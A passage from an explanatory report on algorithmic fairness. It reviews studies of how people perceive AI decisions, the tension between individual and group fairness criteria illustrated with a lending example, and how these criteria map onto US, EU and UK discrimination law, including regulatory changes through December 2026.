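Later studies agree. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, varied both the result and the amount of information about the process in an experiment with 929 people. A favourable result was the strongest predictor of perceived fairness, and the data gave evidence against any overall effect of transparency. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, studied 329 students who received topics for their university courses. Telling students that the process was fair, which does not in itself make it fairer, made no difference to how fair they thought it was. Neither did telling them that an AI rather than a lecturer had assigned the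 topics. Their fairness ratings closely followed how much they liked their topic, but this is only a correlation, since students who felt unfairly treated might also have rated their topic lower.

These studies mostly measure self-interest, which is different from distributive fairness. A person who fails a test has an unfavourable outcome even if the test distributes passes fairly. Of the three experiments, only the one with Mechanical Turk workers also varied fairness between groups, and that fairness mattered much less than the worker's own result.

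People may weigh procedure more heavily before they know their own result. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 US job seekers to make eight choices each between pairs of hiring systems whose features varied at random. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that someone would choose a system.

| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
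|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision, not the AI alone | 27.2 |
| A human reviews rejections on appeal | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| The system explains its decision | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Having a human decide was worth about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. The bias audit, the only feature aimed at differences between groups, mattered least.

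The experiment also tested why people value an appeal. They valued it nearly the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If they wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when the system made more of them. This fits the view that people also value an appeal as a sign of respect, though there are other explanations. The descriptions did not say how often appeals succeeded, and job seekers may doubt that a careless employer would handle them well. The choices were also hypothetical, and applicants gave up nothing by appealing.

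Believing that a process is fair can also have different consequences from believing that its outcomes are fair. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies, almost all from Western democracies, and found that results depended heavily on context. In one study of university admissions, students who thought the process was fair were less likely to consider leaving, while those who thought the outcomes were fair had a higher opinion of the university. Both beliefs made students less likely to protest.

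Models optimised for equal outcomes may use a process that favours the disadvantaged group. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, asked 1,193 US residents about algorithms that help to decide on job interviews or bail. People of all political views gave favourable ratings to an algorithm that treated similar people alike and poor ratings to one that favoured historically privileged groups. They disagreed about one that favoured historically marginalised groups. For hiring, liberals rated it as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives thought it as unfair as favouring the privileged. For bail, participants split by race, with racial minorities approving of it and white participants disapproving. Telling participants about past discrimination did not change their ratings.

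The descriptions gave no selection rates, so the experiments do not show whether people would accept unequal treatment that closes a known gap. A study by Nyarko and colleagues, which Starke and colleagues describe, comes closer to testing this. Participants generally opposed using race and gender to predict defendants' risk before trial, but their support rose substantially when they learned that doing so could lead to better outcomes for minorities.

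## Whether individual and group fairness conflict

Closing a gap in selection rates between groups can mean treating equally qualified people differently, so many researchers think that individual and group fairness conflict. Brun and Meliou give the usual argument with an example about lending. Their group criterion is statistical parity, and their individual criterion is the flipping test, under which two applicants who differ only in race get the same decision. Suppose one race tends to earn less. If the lender approves everyone above a certain income, it passes the flipping test but approves a smaller share of the poorer race. If it approves equal shares, some people of the poorer race get loans while people of the other race with higher incomes do not. Brun and Meliou conclude that a lender can meet both criteria only in a degenerate way, such as by lending to nobody.

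### What equal rates cost in the loan example

With 90 loans to make, equal selection rates mean 45 loans in each group. The counterfactually fair rule described earlier produced that split by replacing 15 high-income borrowers in A with 15 low-income ones in B, which cut the number of loans repaid from 72 to 63. The 15 people refused in A have the same income as 30 people in B who got loans.

A lender that ignores the group cannot avoid this cost. Suppose it gives every high-income applicant a chance h of a loan and every low-income applicant a chance l. The selection rates are then 0.6h + 0.4l in A and 0.3h + 0.7l in B, which are equal only if h = l. To equalize them, the lender must choose borrowers by a lottery that ignores income too, and about 42 of the 90 loans are repaid.

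With more than two income bands, Brun and Meliou's conclusion also depends on the premise that nobody should lose a loan to someone with a lower income, which goes beyond their definition of individual fairness. Suppose group A has 50 high, 30 middle and 20 low earners, and group B has 20, 30 and 50. Without that premise, a lender could approve only the middle band, which would give loans to 30% of each group and treat people with the same income alike. No sensible lender would do this, because it would turn away the people most likely to repay.

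A lender that does take the group into account can choose how much of each kind of unfairness to accept. In the example with two income bands, the choices follow an equation:

(A's selection rate − B's selection rate) + g = 0.3 × (h − l)

Here h and l are the chances of a loan for high-income and low-income applicants in A, and g is the average advantage that applicants in B have over applicants in A with the same income. The factor 0.3 is the difference between the groups' shares of high-income applicants. If the lender favours high incomes at all, the right-hand side is above zero, so either the groups' selection rates must differ or applicants with the same income must have different chances of a loan.

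| Rule for 90 loans | Chance with a high income (A, B) | Chance with a low income (A, B) | Selection rates (A, B) | Loans repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present program | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 60%, 30% | 72 |
| Equal rates | 75%, 100% | 0%, 21% | 45%, 45% | 63 |
| Neither gap above 10 points | 77%, 87% | 10%, 20% | 50%, 40% | 61 |
| Lottery | 45%, 45% | 45%, 45% | 45%, 45% | 42 |

### The general proof

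Benítez-Peña and colleagues give a short proof for programs that produce scores. Suppose the scores are distributed differently in the two groups. Engineers adjust the scores without changing the model, so that both groups have the same distribution and the scores change as little as possible.

1. The adjustment that changes the scores least moves both groups to a common distribution that lies between the original two. Since the groups start in different places, it has to move them differently.
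2. Some score must therefore become one value for a member of A and another for a member of B.
3. Two people with that score were at distance 0 from each other, and the Lipschitz condition allows no difference in treatment at distance 0, however large the constant L.

Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, prove the result and illustrate the adjustment with predicted college grades. They match men and women at the same percentile within their own sex and give both the average of their predictions. Suppose that women's predicted grades are 0.2 higher than men's at every percentile. The adjustment raises every man's prediction by 0.1 and lowers every woman's by 0.1, so a man and a woman who both had 3.4 now have 3.5 and 3.3. If the college goes halfway towards parity, they have 3.45 and 3.35, and the Lipschitz condition still fails.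 Adding the same random noise to both predictions does not help, because the two predictions still differ on average.

The proof assumes that the scores do not already satisfy parity and that the adjustment covers every possible score in every group. It also assumes that the adjustment loses as little accuracy as possible, which rules out giving everyone the same score. Critics dispute its measure of similarity. Two people with the same score are at distance 0 whatever their group, so the proof takes the score, and the measured features behind it, as a true account of who is similar. Xu and Strohmer point out that the adjustment also treats similar people alike if "similar" means having the same position within one's own group, since the man and the woman at the 80th percentile get the same predicted grade.

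They also examine a looser condition, under which people whose scores are less than ε apart must get results less than δ apart. Two people with the same score can then get slightly different results. If M is the largest change that the adjustment makes to anyone's score, full parity is sure to meet this condition when M is at most (δ − ε)/2. In the grades example M is 0.1, so with ε = 0.05 a δ of 0.25 is enough. With a δ of 0.15, the college can go only halfway to parity and still be sure of meeting the condition.

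### When similar treatment guarantees equal rates

Dwork and colleagues had already worked out when the Lipschitz condition implies statistical parity. This depends on the Earthmover distance between the groups, which is the smallest average distance, on the measure of similarity, that members of one group would have to move to give both groups the same distribution. Here, 30 of the 100 people in B would have to move from low to high income, so if high-income and low-income applicants are at distance 1, the Earthmover distance is 0.3.

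According to the theorem, no program that meets the condition can have selection rates further apart than this distance. This is because, if each person in A is paired with someone in B, the two people's chances of a loan can differ by no more than the distance between them, so the groups' average chances can differ by no more than the average distance within pairs. The smallest such average over all pairings is the Earthmover distance. Dwork and colleagues also proved that, if no two people are more than 1 apart, some program that meets the condition reaches this limit, as the loan program does with its gap of 30 points. The condition therefore guarantees nearly equal rates only if the groups are close on the measure, although some programs, such as a lottery, can have equal rates anyway.

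If a regulator decides that high and low incomes are only 0.2 apart, the Earthmover distance between the groups falls to 0.06. The most profitable rule for 90 loans then gives high-income applicants a 56% chance of a loan and low-income applicants a 36% chance. The two groups' selection rates are 48% and 42%, but only about 48 borrowers repay. The rates are close because the regulator has required the lender to treat people with different incomes almost alike.

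Dwork and colleagues show that leaving parity out can be dangerous when the groups are far apart. In their example, a minority makes up a tenth of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, compared with 10% of everyone else. The measure puts people with low scores close together and far from people with high scores. A lender that dislikes the minority could show everyone with a low score a hostile advertisement, driving away most of the minority and keeping most of its other customers without treating similar people differently. But adding parity to the Lipschitz condition leaves the lender almost no choice. It must treat the minority like its low-scoring neighbours and also like the population as a whole, so it has to show everyone the same mix of advertisements.

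Their remedy, which they call "fair affirmative action", requires parity, keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group and relaxes it between groups. In the loan example it works as follows:

1. **Match B to A.** The method spreads the people in B evenly over the people in A while keeping the total distance as small as possible. B's 30 high-income applicants match high-income applicants in A. Of B's 70 low-income applicants, 30 must also match high-income people, and since all 70 are alike, each has a 3/7 chance of such a match.
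2. **Choose a rule for A.** With 45 loans for each group, the lender gives every high-income applicant in A a 75% chance.
3. **Treat each person in B like her match.** High-income applicants in B also get a 75% chance, and low-income applicants get 3/7 of that, or 32%.

On average, 58.5 of the 90 loans are repaid, compared with 63 under the simpler repair, because the matching does not take into account who would repay. However, the matching prevents the lender from meeting the parity requirement by picking the least creditworthy people in B, which the authors feared a hostile lender might do to justify refusing the group later. The Lipschitz condition between the groups still holds approximately, with an average violation no larger than the distance the matching had to cover.

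Dwork and colleagues also suggest changing the measure until the groups are close. One philosophy of affirmative action holds that measured qualifications don't reflect potential that people had no chance to develop. On that view, the strongest members of a disadvantaged group resemble the strongest members of the other group, even if their scores are lower.

### Whether the measured differences are real

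If the measure of similarity may be wrong, the conflict may come from a disagreement about the data. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate the qualities that a decision-maker would like to judge, such as a student's perseverance, from what it can observe, such as a score on a questionnaire. They call a decision fair if people who are close in the real qualities get similar results. Since nobody observes those qualities directly, fairness depends on an assumption about them, and Friedler and colleagues compare two:

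- **"What you see is what you get":** distances between people in the data nearly match the real distances.
- **"We're all equal":** the real qualities are distributed in nearly the same way in every group, so differences in the data come from bias in how society or the measurement works.

Under the assumption "what you see is what you get", a program that gives similar results to people with similar data is provably fair. Under the assumption "we're all equal", a program that gives every group the same distribution of results is provably non-discriminatory, meaning that it does not distort the differences between groups much more than those within them. Each kind of program fails under the other assumption. If the data are accurate, giving every group the same distribution of results treats similar people differently. If the data are biased against a group, treating people according to their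 data passes the bias on.

In the loan example, the right assumption depends on the quality the lender wants to judge. If that quality is ability to repay, the example supports taking the data at face value, because 20% of low-income applicants repay in both groups. If the lender's records missed some of B's earnings, some people in B recorded as having low incomes would really have high ones, so applicants with low recorded incomes would repay more often in B than in A.

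This check fails if the outcome records are also biased, as arrest records may be. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) points out that a model trained on such records would probably learn to discriminate. The model would still look accurate when tested against the same records. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), which criticises the model of Friedler and colleagues, stresses that the real qualities are unknowable in that model. A court cannot tell from arrest records alone how much of a gap between groups comes from policing.

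Friedler and colleagues also allow a moral reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups may really differ but the decision-maker should treat them as equal, because the difference comes from things outside people's control. The earlier causal model, in which employers' prejudice kept down incomes in B, fits this reading. Lending by background score treats people with the same score alike and equalizes the selection rates, so on this reading individual and group fairness agree. But the 15 low-income borrowers in B still default 80% of the time. Better data would not settle the dispute between the lender and its critics, because they could accept every figure and still disagree about who should bear the cost of those defaults.

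The truth can also lie between the two assumptions. Friedler and colleagues note that bias can exaggerate a real difference. Suppose that 60 people in A and 45 in B really have high incomes, but the records show only 30 in B. If all 105 deserve the same chance at the 90 loans, about 51 should go to A and 39 to B. Lending by recorded income gives B too few loans (30), and lending to both groups at equal rates gives it too many (45).

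### Whether the principles conflict

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that individual and group fairness do not conflict in their underlying moral principles. People usually link individual fairness to consistency and group fairness to egalitarianism. But consistency alone does not determine which cases are alike, as Fleisher also objected, and egalitarian judgements can help decide this. If two people have the same exam score and one took the exam in her second language, an admissions officer may reasonably judge her better qualified.

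Binns therefore wants decision-makers to ask first why the groups differ. He argues that, whatever their answer, they can find a suitable criterion of either kind, individual or group.

| Assumed reason for the gap | Individual criterion | Group criterion |
|---|---|---|
| People's own choices | Similarity judged by features as recorded | Equal calibration |
| Unjust social structures | Similarity judged by features adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

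One of his examples is a bank whose records show that women repay less often than men. The bank finds that its clerks gave men more leeway with late payments, and that women were more likely to be single parents with unpredictable expenses. If it considers these causes unjust, it can use a group criterion and require equal selection rates, or use an individual criterion and adjust women's records before comparing them with men's. Under either approach, a man may lose a loan to a woman with a worse record. If the bank finds no injustice, it can compare the records as they are or require equal calibration, and the man would probably not lose out.

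The loan example supports Binns's claim that the disagreement is between the rows of the table. If incomes are taken as recorded, the original program meets both criteria in the first row. Roemer's rule, which ranks applicants within their own group, treats people of the same rank alike and equalizes the selection rates, so it meets both criteria in the second row. It fails those in the first row, because people with the same income get different decisions and only 60% of borrowers in B repay, compared with 80% in A. Binns also places the COMPAS dispute between the rows, although both sides in it relied on group criteria.

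However, the criteria within a row are not interchangeable. A college might decide that injustice lowered a group's admissions test scores by 100 points and add those points back. This equalizes selection rates only if the groups' scores then have the same spread. Suppose both groups average 1100 after the adjustment, with a standard deviation of 200 in one and 150 in the other. If scores follow a bell curve and the college admits everyone above 1400, it admits 6.7% of the first group and 2.3% of the second. Statistical parity also permits a lender to choose its 45 borrowers in B at random, while judging people by adjusted incomes does not. A decision-maker who accepts Binns's argument therefore still has a reason to check both criteria.

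Binns says that the high-income applicant in A who loses his loan has no complaint unless he disputes the assumption about injustice. But the applicant could agree that employers mistreated people in B and still object that he, rather than the employers, bears the burden of correcting it. Binns recognises that how far a decision-maker should correct inequalities it did not cause is a separate and politically difficult question.

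He also rejects the idea that individual criteria are better because they treat people as individuals. A model gives the same answer to everyone with the same recorded features, so it still judges each person by generalising from a group, though a smaller one. Someone who believes that every case should be judged on its own merits would object to automated decisions whichever kind of criterion they meet, and would want a person to be able to consider facts that the model leaves out.

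### Methods that pursue both

Engineers can limit both individual and group unfairness without first settling the philosophical question. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026), a formal framework for measures of fairness, calls the two kinds of fairness complementary and gives each its own measure, with a tolerance for small differences. In the loan example, the rule that limits both gaps to 10 points is a compromise of this sort.

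Benítez-Peña and colleagues searched for work that explicitly combines the two aims and list 16 studies in their 2026 review. Nine of them intervene during training, most often with a penalty for each kind of unfairness:

total loss = prediction errors + λ₁ × group unfairness + λ₂ × individual unfairness

The group term might be the gap in selection rates, and the individual term the average difference in scores between similar people. The engineer sets the weights, λ₁ for the group term and λ₂ for the individual term. With both at zero, training optimizes only accuracy. Raising λ₁ alone pushes the model towards equal selection rates, and raising λ₂ alone pushes it towards giving similar people similar scores.

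Other methods change the data. Zemel and colleagues (2013) replace each person's record with a representation built from a few typical cases, or prototypes, so that similar people get similar representations and both groups are equally likely to match each prototype. A model that learns from these representations should select people from both groups at nearly equal rates. In the loan example, the prototypes would have to hide much of the income difference between A and B, so accuracy would be lost when the data is changed rather than when the decision is made.

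A third approach changes a finished model's decisions. Group criteria are averages, so an engineer can satisfy them by changing almost anybody's decision. *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018) chooses whose decisions to change so that individual fairness improves as well. *Priority-based Post-Processing Bias Mitigation for Individual and Group Fairness* (2021) argues that earlier methods, which choose people at random, may miss those who were treated worst. Its algorithm corrects the most unfairly treated people first, and it runs faster and changes fewer decisions than earlier methods.

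Such corrections serve both aims when unequal treatment causes part of the gap between groups. In the earlier variant of the loan program that refused ten of B's high-income applicants, approving those ten would remove the unequal treatment and cut the gap from 40 points to 30. Applicants with the same income would then get the same decision. To close the remaining gap, the lender would have to change how it uses income or treat applicants with the same income differently in B's favour.

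The same tension appears in real data. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) reports that individual fairness fell when Zhou used a tool on the Adult census data to repair disparate impact. Xu and Strohmer calculated how close to parity a model can get while still guaranteed to meet their looser condition. They used linear regression to predict the grades of 20,454 law students, grouped as white or non-white, and crime rates in 1,994 US communities, grouped by the share of residents who are African American.

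| Data | Largest possible change to a prediction (M) | δ − ε needed to guarantee full parity | δ − ε needed to guarantee 30% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law students' grades | 0.959 | 1.92 | 0.58 |
| Crime rates | 1.045 | 2.09 | 0.63 |

The guarantee grows in proportion to the tolerance, so 60% of the required tolerance covers 60% of the way to parity. The theorem gives worst-case guarantees, and M is an upper bound. Most predictions change by much less, so a model may meet the condition closer to parity than the theorem guarantees. The figures do not measure how much individual fairness engineers lose in practice.

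Randomised decisions give engineers more options but do not remove the conflict. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) studies settings where people change their features in response to a rule. It looks for a randomised rule for each group that makes selection rates equal across groups. It finds that a solution may not exist if the rates must be exactly equal, so it allows them to differ by a set amount.

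There is little evidence on how much computation fairness methods need. Benítez-Peña and colleagues found only one study that systematically analysed fairness, accuracy and computation together. The method in that study, by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver, reweights training records and took between 0.03 and 453 seconds in its tests. A method by Liu and Wong, which trains a model against an adversary that predicts people's group, takes an estimated 30 to 45 minutes on the Adult data and 45 to 60 minutes on COMPAS. Other methods retrain several models and need more computation.

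The tests also cover few kinds of decision. Nine of the 16 works in the review use the Adult data and eight use COMPAS, while images and text hardly appear. Only nine have published their code, which makes the reported results harder to check. Most methods require data on everyone's group during training, which lenders and employers often lack or may not be allowed to use. The review also found little guidance on how to set the weights. In the loan example, a lender setting them would have to decide how differently it would treat two people with the same income to bring the groups' selection rates one point closer.

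## How the criteria relate to discrimination in law

A lender may be breaking the law if it treats two people with the same income differently to bring the selection rates of different groups closer together. US, EU and UK law all separate discrimination by treatment from discrimination by effect. The fairness criteria resemble these legal tests, but no criterion matches a test exactly.

### Treatment and effect

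In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes disparate treatment as intentional discrimination and disparate impact as discrimination based on effects, so a neutral practice can be unlawful without proof of intent. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the company required a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Congress added disparate impact to the statute in 1991.

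EU directives and the UK's Equality Act 2010 use the terms direct and indirect discrimination.

| | Test | Defence | Role of less discriminatory alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (US) | The employer treated someone worse because of a protected characteristic | The real reason was something else. A few jobs may require a particular sex, religion or national origin, but never a race | None |
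| Disparate impact (US) | A particular practice causes worse results for a group | The practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | The claimant can still win by showing an equally effective alternative that the employer refuses to adopt |
| Direct discrimination (EU, UK) | Someone receives less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic | Specific exceptions only, though age is easier to justify | None |
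| Indirect discrimination (EU, UK) | A neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage | The rule is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim | Part of the defence: a rule is hard to justify if a milder one would do |

In the US the claimant has to produce the alternative, while in Europe the organisation has to defend its own rule as necessary.

Good intentions do not excuse direct discrimination. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a British council let people over the state pension age swim free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay and his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council only meant to help pensioners.

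### What each criterion can prove

The attribute-flipping test is close to the legal idea of disparate treatment. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court explained that courts can find out whether sex caused a decision by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. Failing the attribute-flipping test is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence of unlawful treatment. UK law, for example, requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants, and a program that gives them extra time on an exam will fail the test.

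Passing the test, meaning that a decision stays the same when only the person's recorded ethnicity changes, proves much less than failing it. A lender that picks postcodes in order to keep out an ethnic group commits disparate treatment, even if its program never receives anyone's ethnicity. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar case in 2015, in which a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres up, out of reach, in a mostly Roma district. Changing the ethnicity on one customer's record would not have changed the height of the meter, but the Court held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company did it because of the residents' ethnic origin, and might otherwise be indirect discrimination.

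Statistical parity resembles disparate impact law without the defence that a practice is justified. In law, a gap in selection rates opens the inquiry, but an employer that justifies its practice can lawfully keep the gap. Equal overall rates do not end the inquiry. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of black candidates for promotion passed a state agency's written test, against 80% of white candidates. The agency then promoted 23% of the black candidates and 14% of the white ones, and argued that these final rates defeated the discrimination claim. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Title VII protects individuals, and the test had already denied some of them the chance to be promoted.

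Predictive parity and calibration bear on the defence, since an employer will want to show that its scores are informative. But accuracy does not excuse treating people differently by group. A Los Angeles utility required women to contribute about 15% more to its pension fund because women live longer on average. The US Supreme Court held this unlawful in 1978, even though the average was correct. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ended an exemption that had let insurers set different prices for men and women. Hedden was inclined to think that fairness does not always require ignoring group membership when it improves a prediction, but the law usually does require this for race and sex.

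None of the four legal tests requires equal error rates, but a claimant could use a gap in error rates to argue that a practice serves its purpose badly for one group. A failure of counterfactual fairness mostly points towards disparate impact, because it shows that a neutral rule is passing on a disadvantage that arose elsewhere. The Lipschitz condition, which requires similar people to be treated similarly, is broader than discrimination law. For example, an employer that prefers fans of its owner's football team treats similar people differently, but this is discrimination only if the preference is connected to a protected characteristic.

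Edwin Eboigbe classifies unfairness by its cause rather than by fairness metric. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026), a discriminatory rule written into the code falls under disparate treatment, a pattern learned from skewed data falls under disparate impact, and an untested design choice falls under a less developed theory, a duty to investigate. Any of the three could produce the same unequal selection rates, so a lawyer cannot tell from the metric alone which claim to bring.

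### The four-fifths rule and the steps after it

The four-fifths rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which four US federal agencies adopted together. It treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule concerns employment, so suppose the 200 people in the running example are applying for jobs. The employer hires everyone with a high test score, and 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers would do the job well. The earlier numbers still apply. The employer hires 60% of group A and 30% of group B, a ratio of 0.5, well below 0.8.

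The ratio of selection rates is only an initial screen. If each group has ten applicants and an employer hires five from one and three from the other, the ratio is 0.6, but the difference could easily be due to chance. US courts therefore also consider statistical significance, often looking for a gap of more than two or three standard deviations. In the earlier example, the gap is just over four standard deviations.

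The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel describes three steps for the rest of the case in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). In the first, the claimant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The practice is easy to identify here because the employer uses only the test, but the Office of Legal Counsel also wants claimants to show that the practice itself, and not some external factor, caused the gap. An employer could answer that unequal schooling caused it. If the requirement is read broadly, that answer would have defeated the claim in *Griggs*, where segregated schools had given black workers an inferior education. The UK Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Essop v Home Office* (2017). Older and ethnic-minority staff passed a promotion test less often, nobody knew why, and the Court held that the claimants did not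 have to explain the reason.

In the second step, the employer must show that the test is job related and consistent with business necessity. It has good evidence, because the correlation between passing the test and doing the job well is about 0.6, though a real employer, like a real lender, could only estimate this figure. The 1978 guidelines call for a formal validation study, with 34 essential items of documentation for a study of this type. The Office of Legal Counsel considers this standard far too demanding. In its view, aptitude tests are presumptively job related, and only irrational or arbitrary practices should fail.

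If the employer succeeds, the claimant can propose an alternative. Suppose a paid work trial would identify everyone who would do the job well. The employer would then hire 56 people from A and 38 from B, a ratio of 0.68. Even this error-free procedure fails the four-fifths rule, but the third step requires only that the alternative have less impact and work as well. The parties would probably dispute the cost of the trial. The Office of Legal Counsel would reject the alternative if its cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable, which makes this step very hard for claimants to win. Hiring 45 people from each group would not count as an alternative under any reading, because only 63 of the 90 would do the job well, compared with 72 under the test.

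### Why a repair can itself be discrimination

Hiring 45 from each group also means using different cutoffs for A and B. This is illegal in US employment, because the 1991 amendments to Title VII forbid employers to adjust scores or use different cutoffs on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The rejected high scorers in A could sue for disparate treatment, and under *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), members of a majority group face no extra burden when they do.

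Less direct ways of correcting a disparity are more contested. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others, because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a claim. The Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

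Lawyers disagree about which half of that ruling covers a machine-learning model. Kroll and colleagues, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), conclude from *Ricci* that fairness should be built in from the start, since correcting a model after seeing its results by race might be unlawful. Pauline Kim replied the same year, in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, that the firefighters had studied for a particular exam and lost what they had earned, whereas an employer that audits a model and changes it for future applicants takes nothing from anyone. Her distinction seems sound for a new version of a model, but weaker when the employer corrects a ranking it has already produced.

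Some engineers try to avoid the problem by using group membership only during training, so that the finished model never receives it. Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova showed in 2018 that such a model can still favour a group by giving weight to inputs that merely correlate with membership. The model passes the flipping test, but it has much the same effect as openly using separate cutoffs and is less accurate.

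The Office of Legal Counsel goes much further than *Ricci*, arguing that even a neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer that chooses one of two equally accurate models because it produces less racial disparity has discriminated against the group whose share of selections falls. This is hard to reconcile with the third step of the disparate-impact test, under which an employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with less impact. The argument also relies on a concurring opinion in *Ricci* and a dissent from a refusal to hear another case, neither of which is binding law.

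In Europe the limits come from the rules on positive action. UK employers may prefer a candidate from an under-represented group only if she is as qualified as her rival and they have no policy of always preferring that group. That would allow a tie-break between two high scorers, one from A and one from B, but not a lower cutoff for B. The EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but this permission does not extend to using separate cutoffs to close a gap.

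### Whether one metric can stand in for European law

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that no metric could reproduce the way European courts decide indirect discrimination cases. In each one, judges determine which groups to compare, how large a disadvantage matters, what evidence to accept and whether the aim justifies the harm. The three call this approach contextual equality.

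Employees in Britain once needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal, and 77.4% of men met that condition, against 68.9% of women. In 1999 the Court of Justice thought these figures did not appear to show a considerable difference, but left the decision to the British courts. In 2000 the House of Lords decided, by a majority, that the difference was large enough to need justification, but that the government had justified the rule. Under the four-fifths rule, the case would have ended at the start, because the ratio of the two rates is 0.89, which is above the 0.8 threshold.

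Wachter and colleagues also worry that people will not notice discrimination by software. A shopper may see that a guard follows only some customers, but a refused loan applicant seldom knows what anyone else was offered. Wachter and colleagues therefore want organisations to publish a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, as evidence for judges. It compares a group's share of those refused with its share of those accepted, within categories that could legitimately explain the difference. In the loan example, B makes up 64% of those refused and 33% of those accepted overall. Within each income band the disparity disappears, as it does under conditional statistical parity.

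Choosing income as the explanatory category therefore nearly decides the case. Wachter and colleagues can answer that a court may reject the category, which is why they offer only a statistic and leave the verdict to the court.

Engineers have a more practical complaint. They must decide whether to release a program before any judge has seen it, and they can at least use a crude threshold to decide when to consult a lawyer. This does not refute the argument about what courts do, but engineers need more guidance than "it depends on the context."

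Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that some biased software discriminates directly, for instance when a model relies on a feature that matches a protected group exactly, as the pension age did in *James*. Lawyers tend to assume that biased software discriminates indirectly. If the paper is right, fewer cases depend on weighing up a justification, and testing whether a model relies on the group or a perfect proxy resolves more cases than the contextual view implies.

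### The law in December 2026

The US federal government has been abandoning disparate impact since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 against it. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion requested by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The office concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they pushed employers towards decisions based on race. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

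Agencies then acted quickly. On 29 June the EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, so employers can no longer use good-faith reliance on them as a defense, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). The Education Department dropped its disparate-impact rule in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the Federal Trade Commission later renounced disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In October the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026).

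The EEOC next voted 2–1 on 8 December to withdraw the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on employee selection, which contain the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. National Law Review reported that under the EEOC's July plans, the withdrawal would take effect in January 2027 and other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. The federal personnel office, OPM, has meanwhile issued a rule removing the guidelines from its own hiring regulations.

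On the same day, the EEOC also voted to stop collecting yearly figures from large companies on the race and sex of their staff. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) quotes the chair, Andrea Lucas, as saying that using demographic data becomes unlawful once the data motivate a decision even in part. Checking any group criterion requires such data. An employer can still measure its selection rates, but it now has to consider who sees the results and how they act on them.

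None of this repeals the statute. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the June opinion is neither a court ruling nor legislation, and that it binds only the EEOC. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that New York has amended its human rights law to allow such claims expressly, and warns that employers risk liability whether they keep a neutral practice or change it. Lenders face a similar question under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act because the federal consumer finance regulator proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from its rules.

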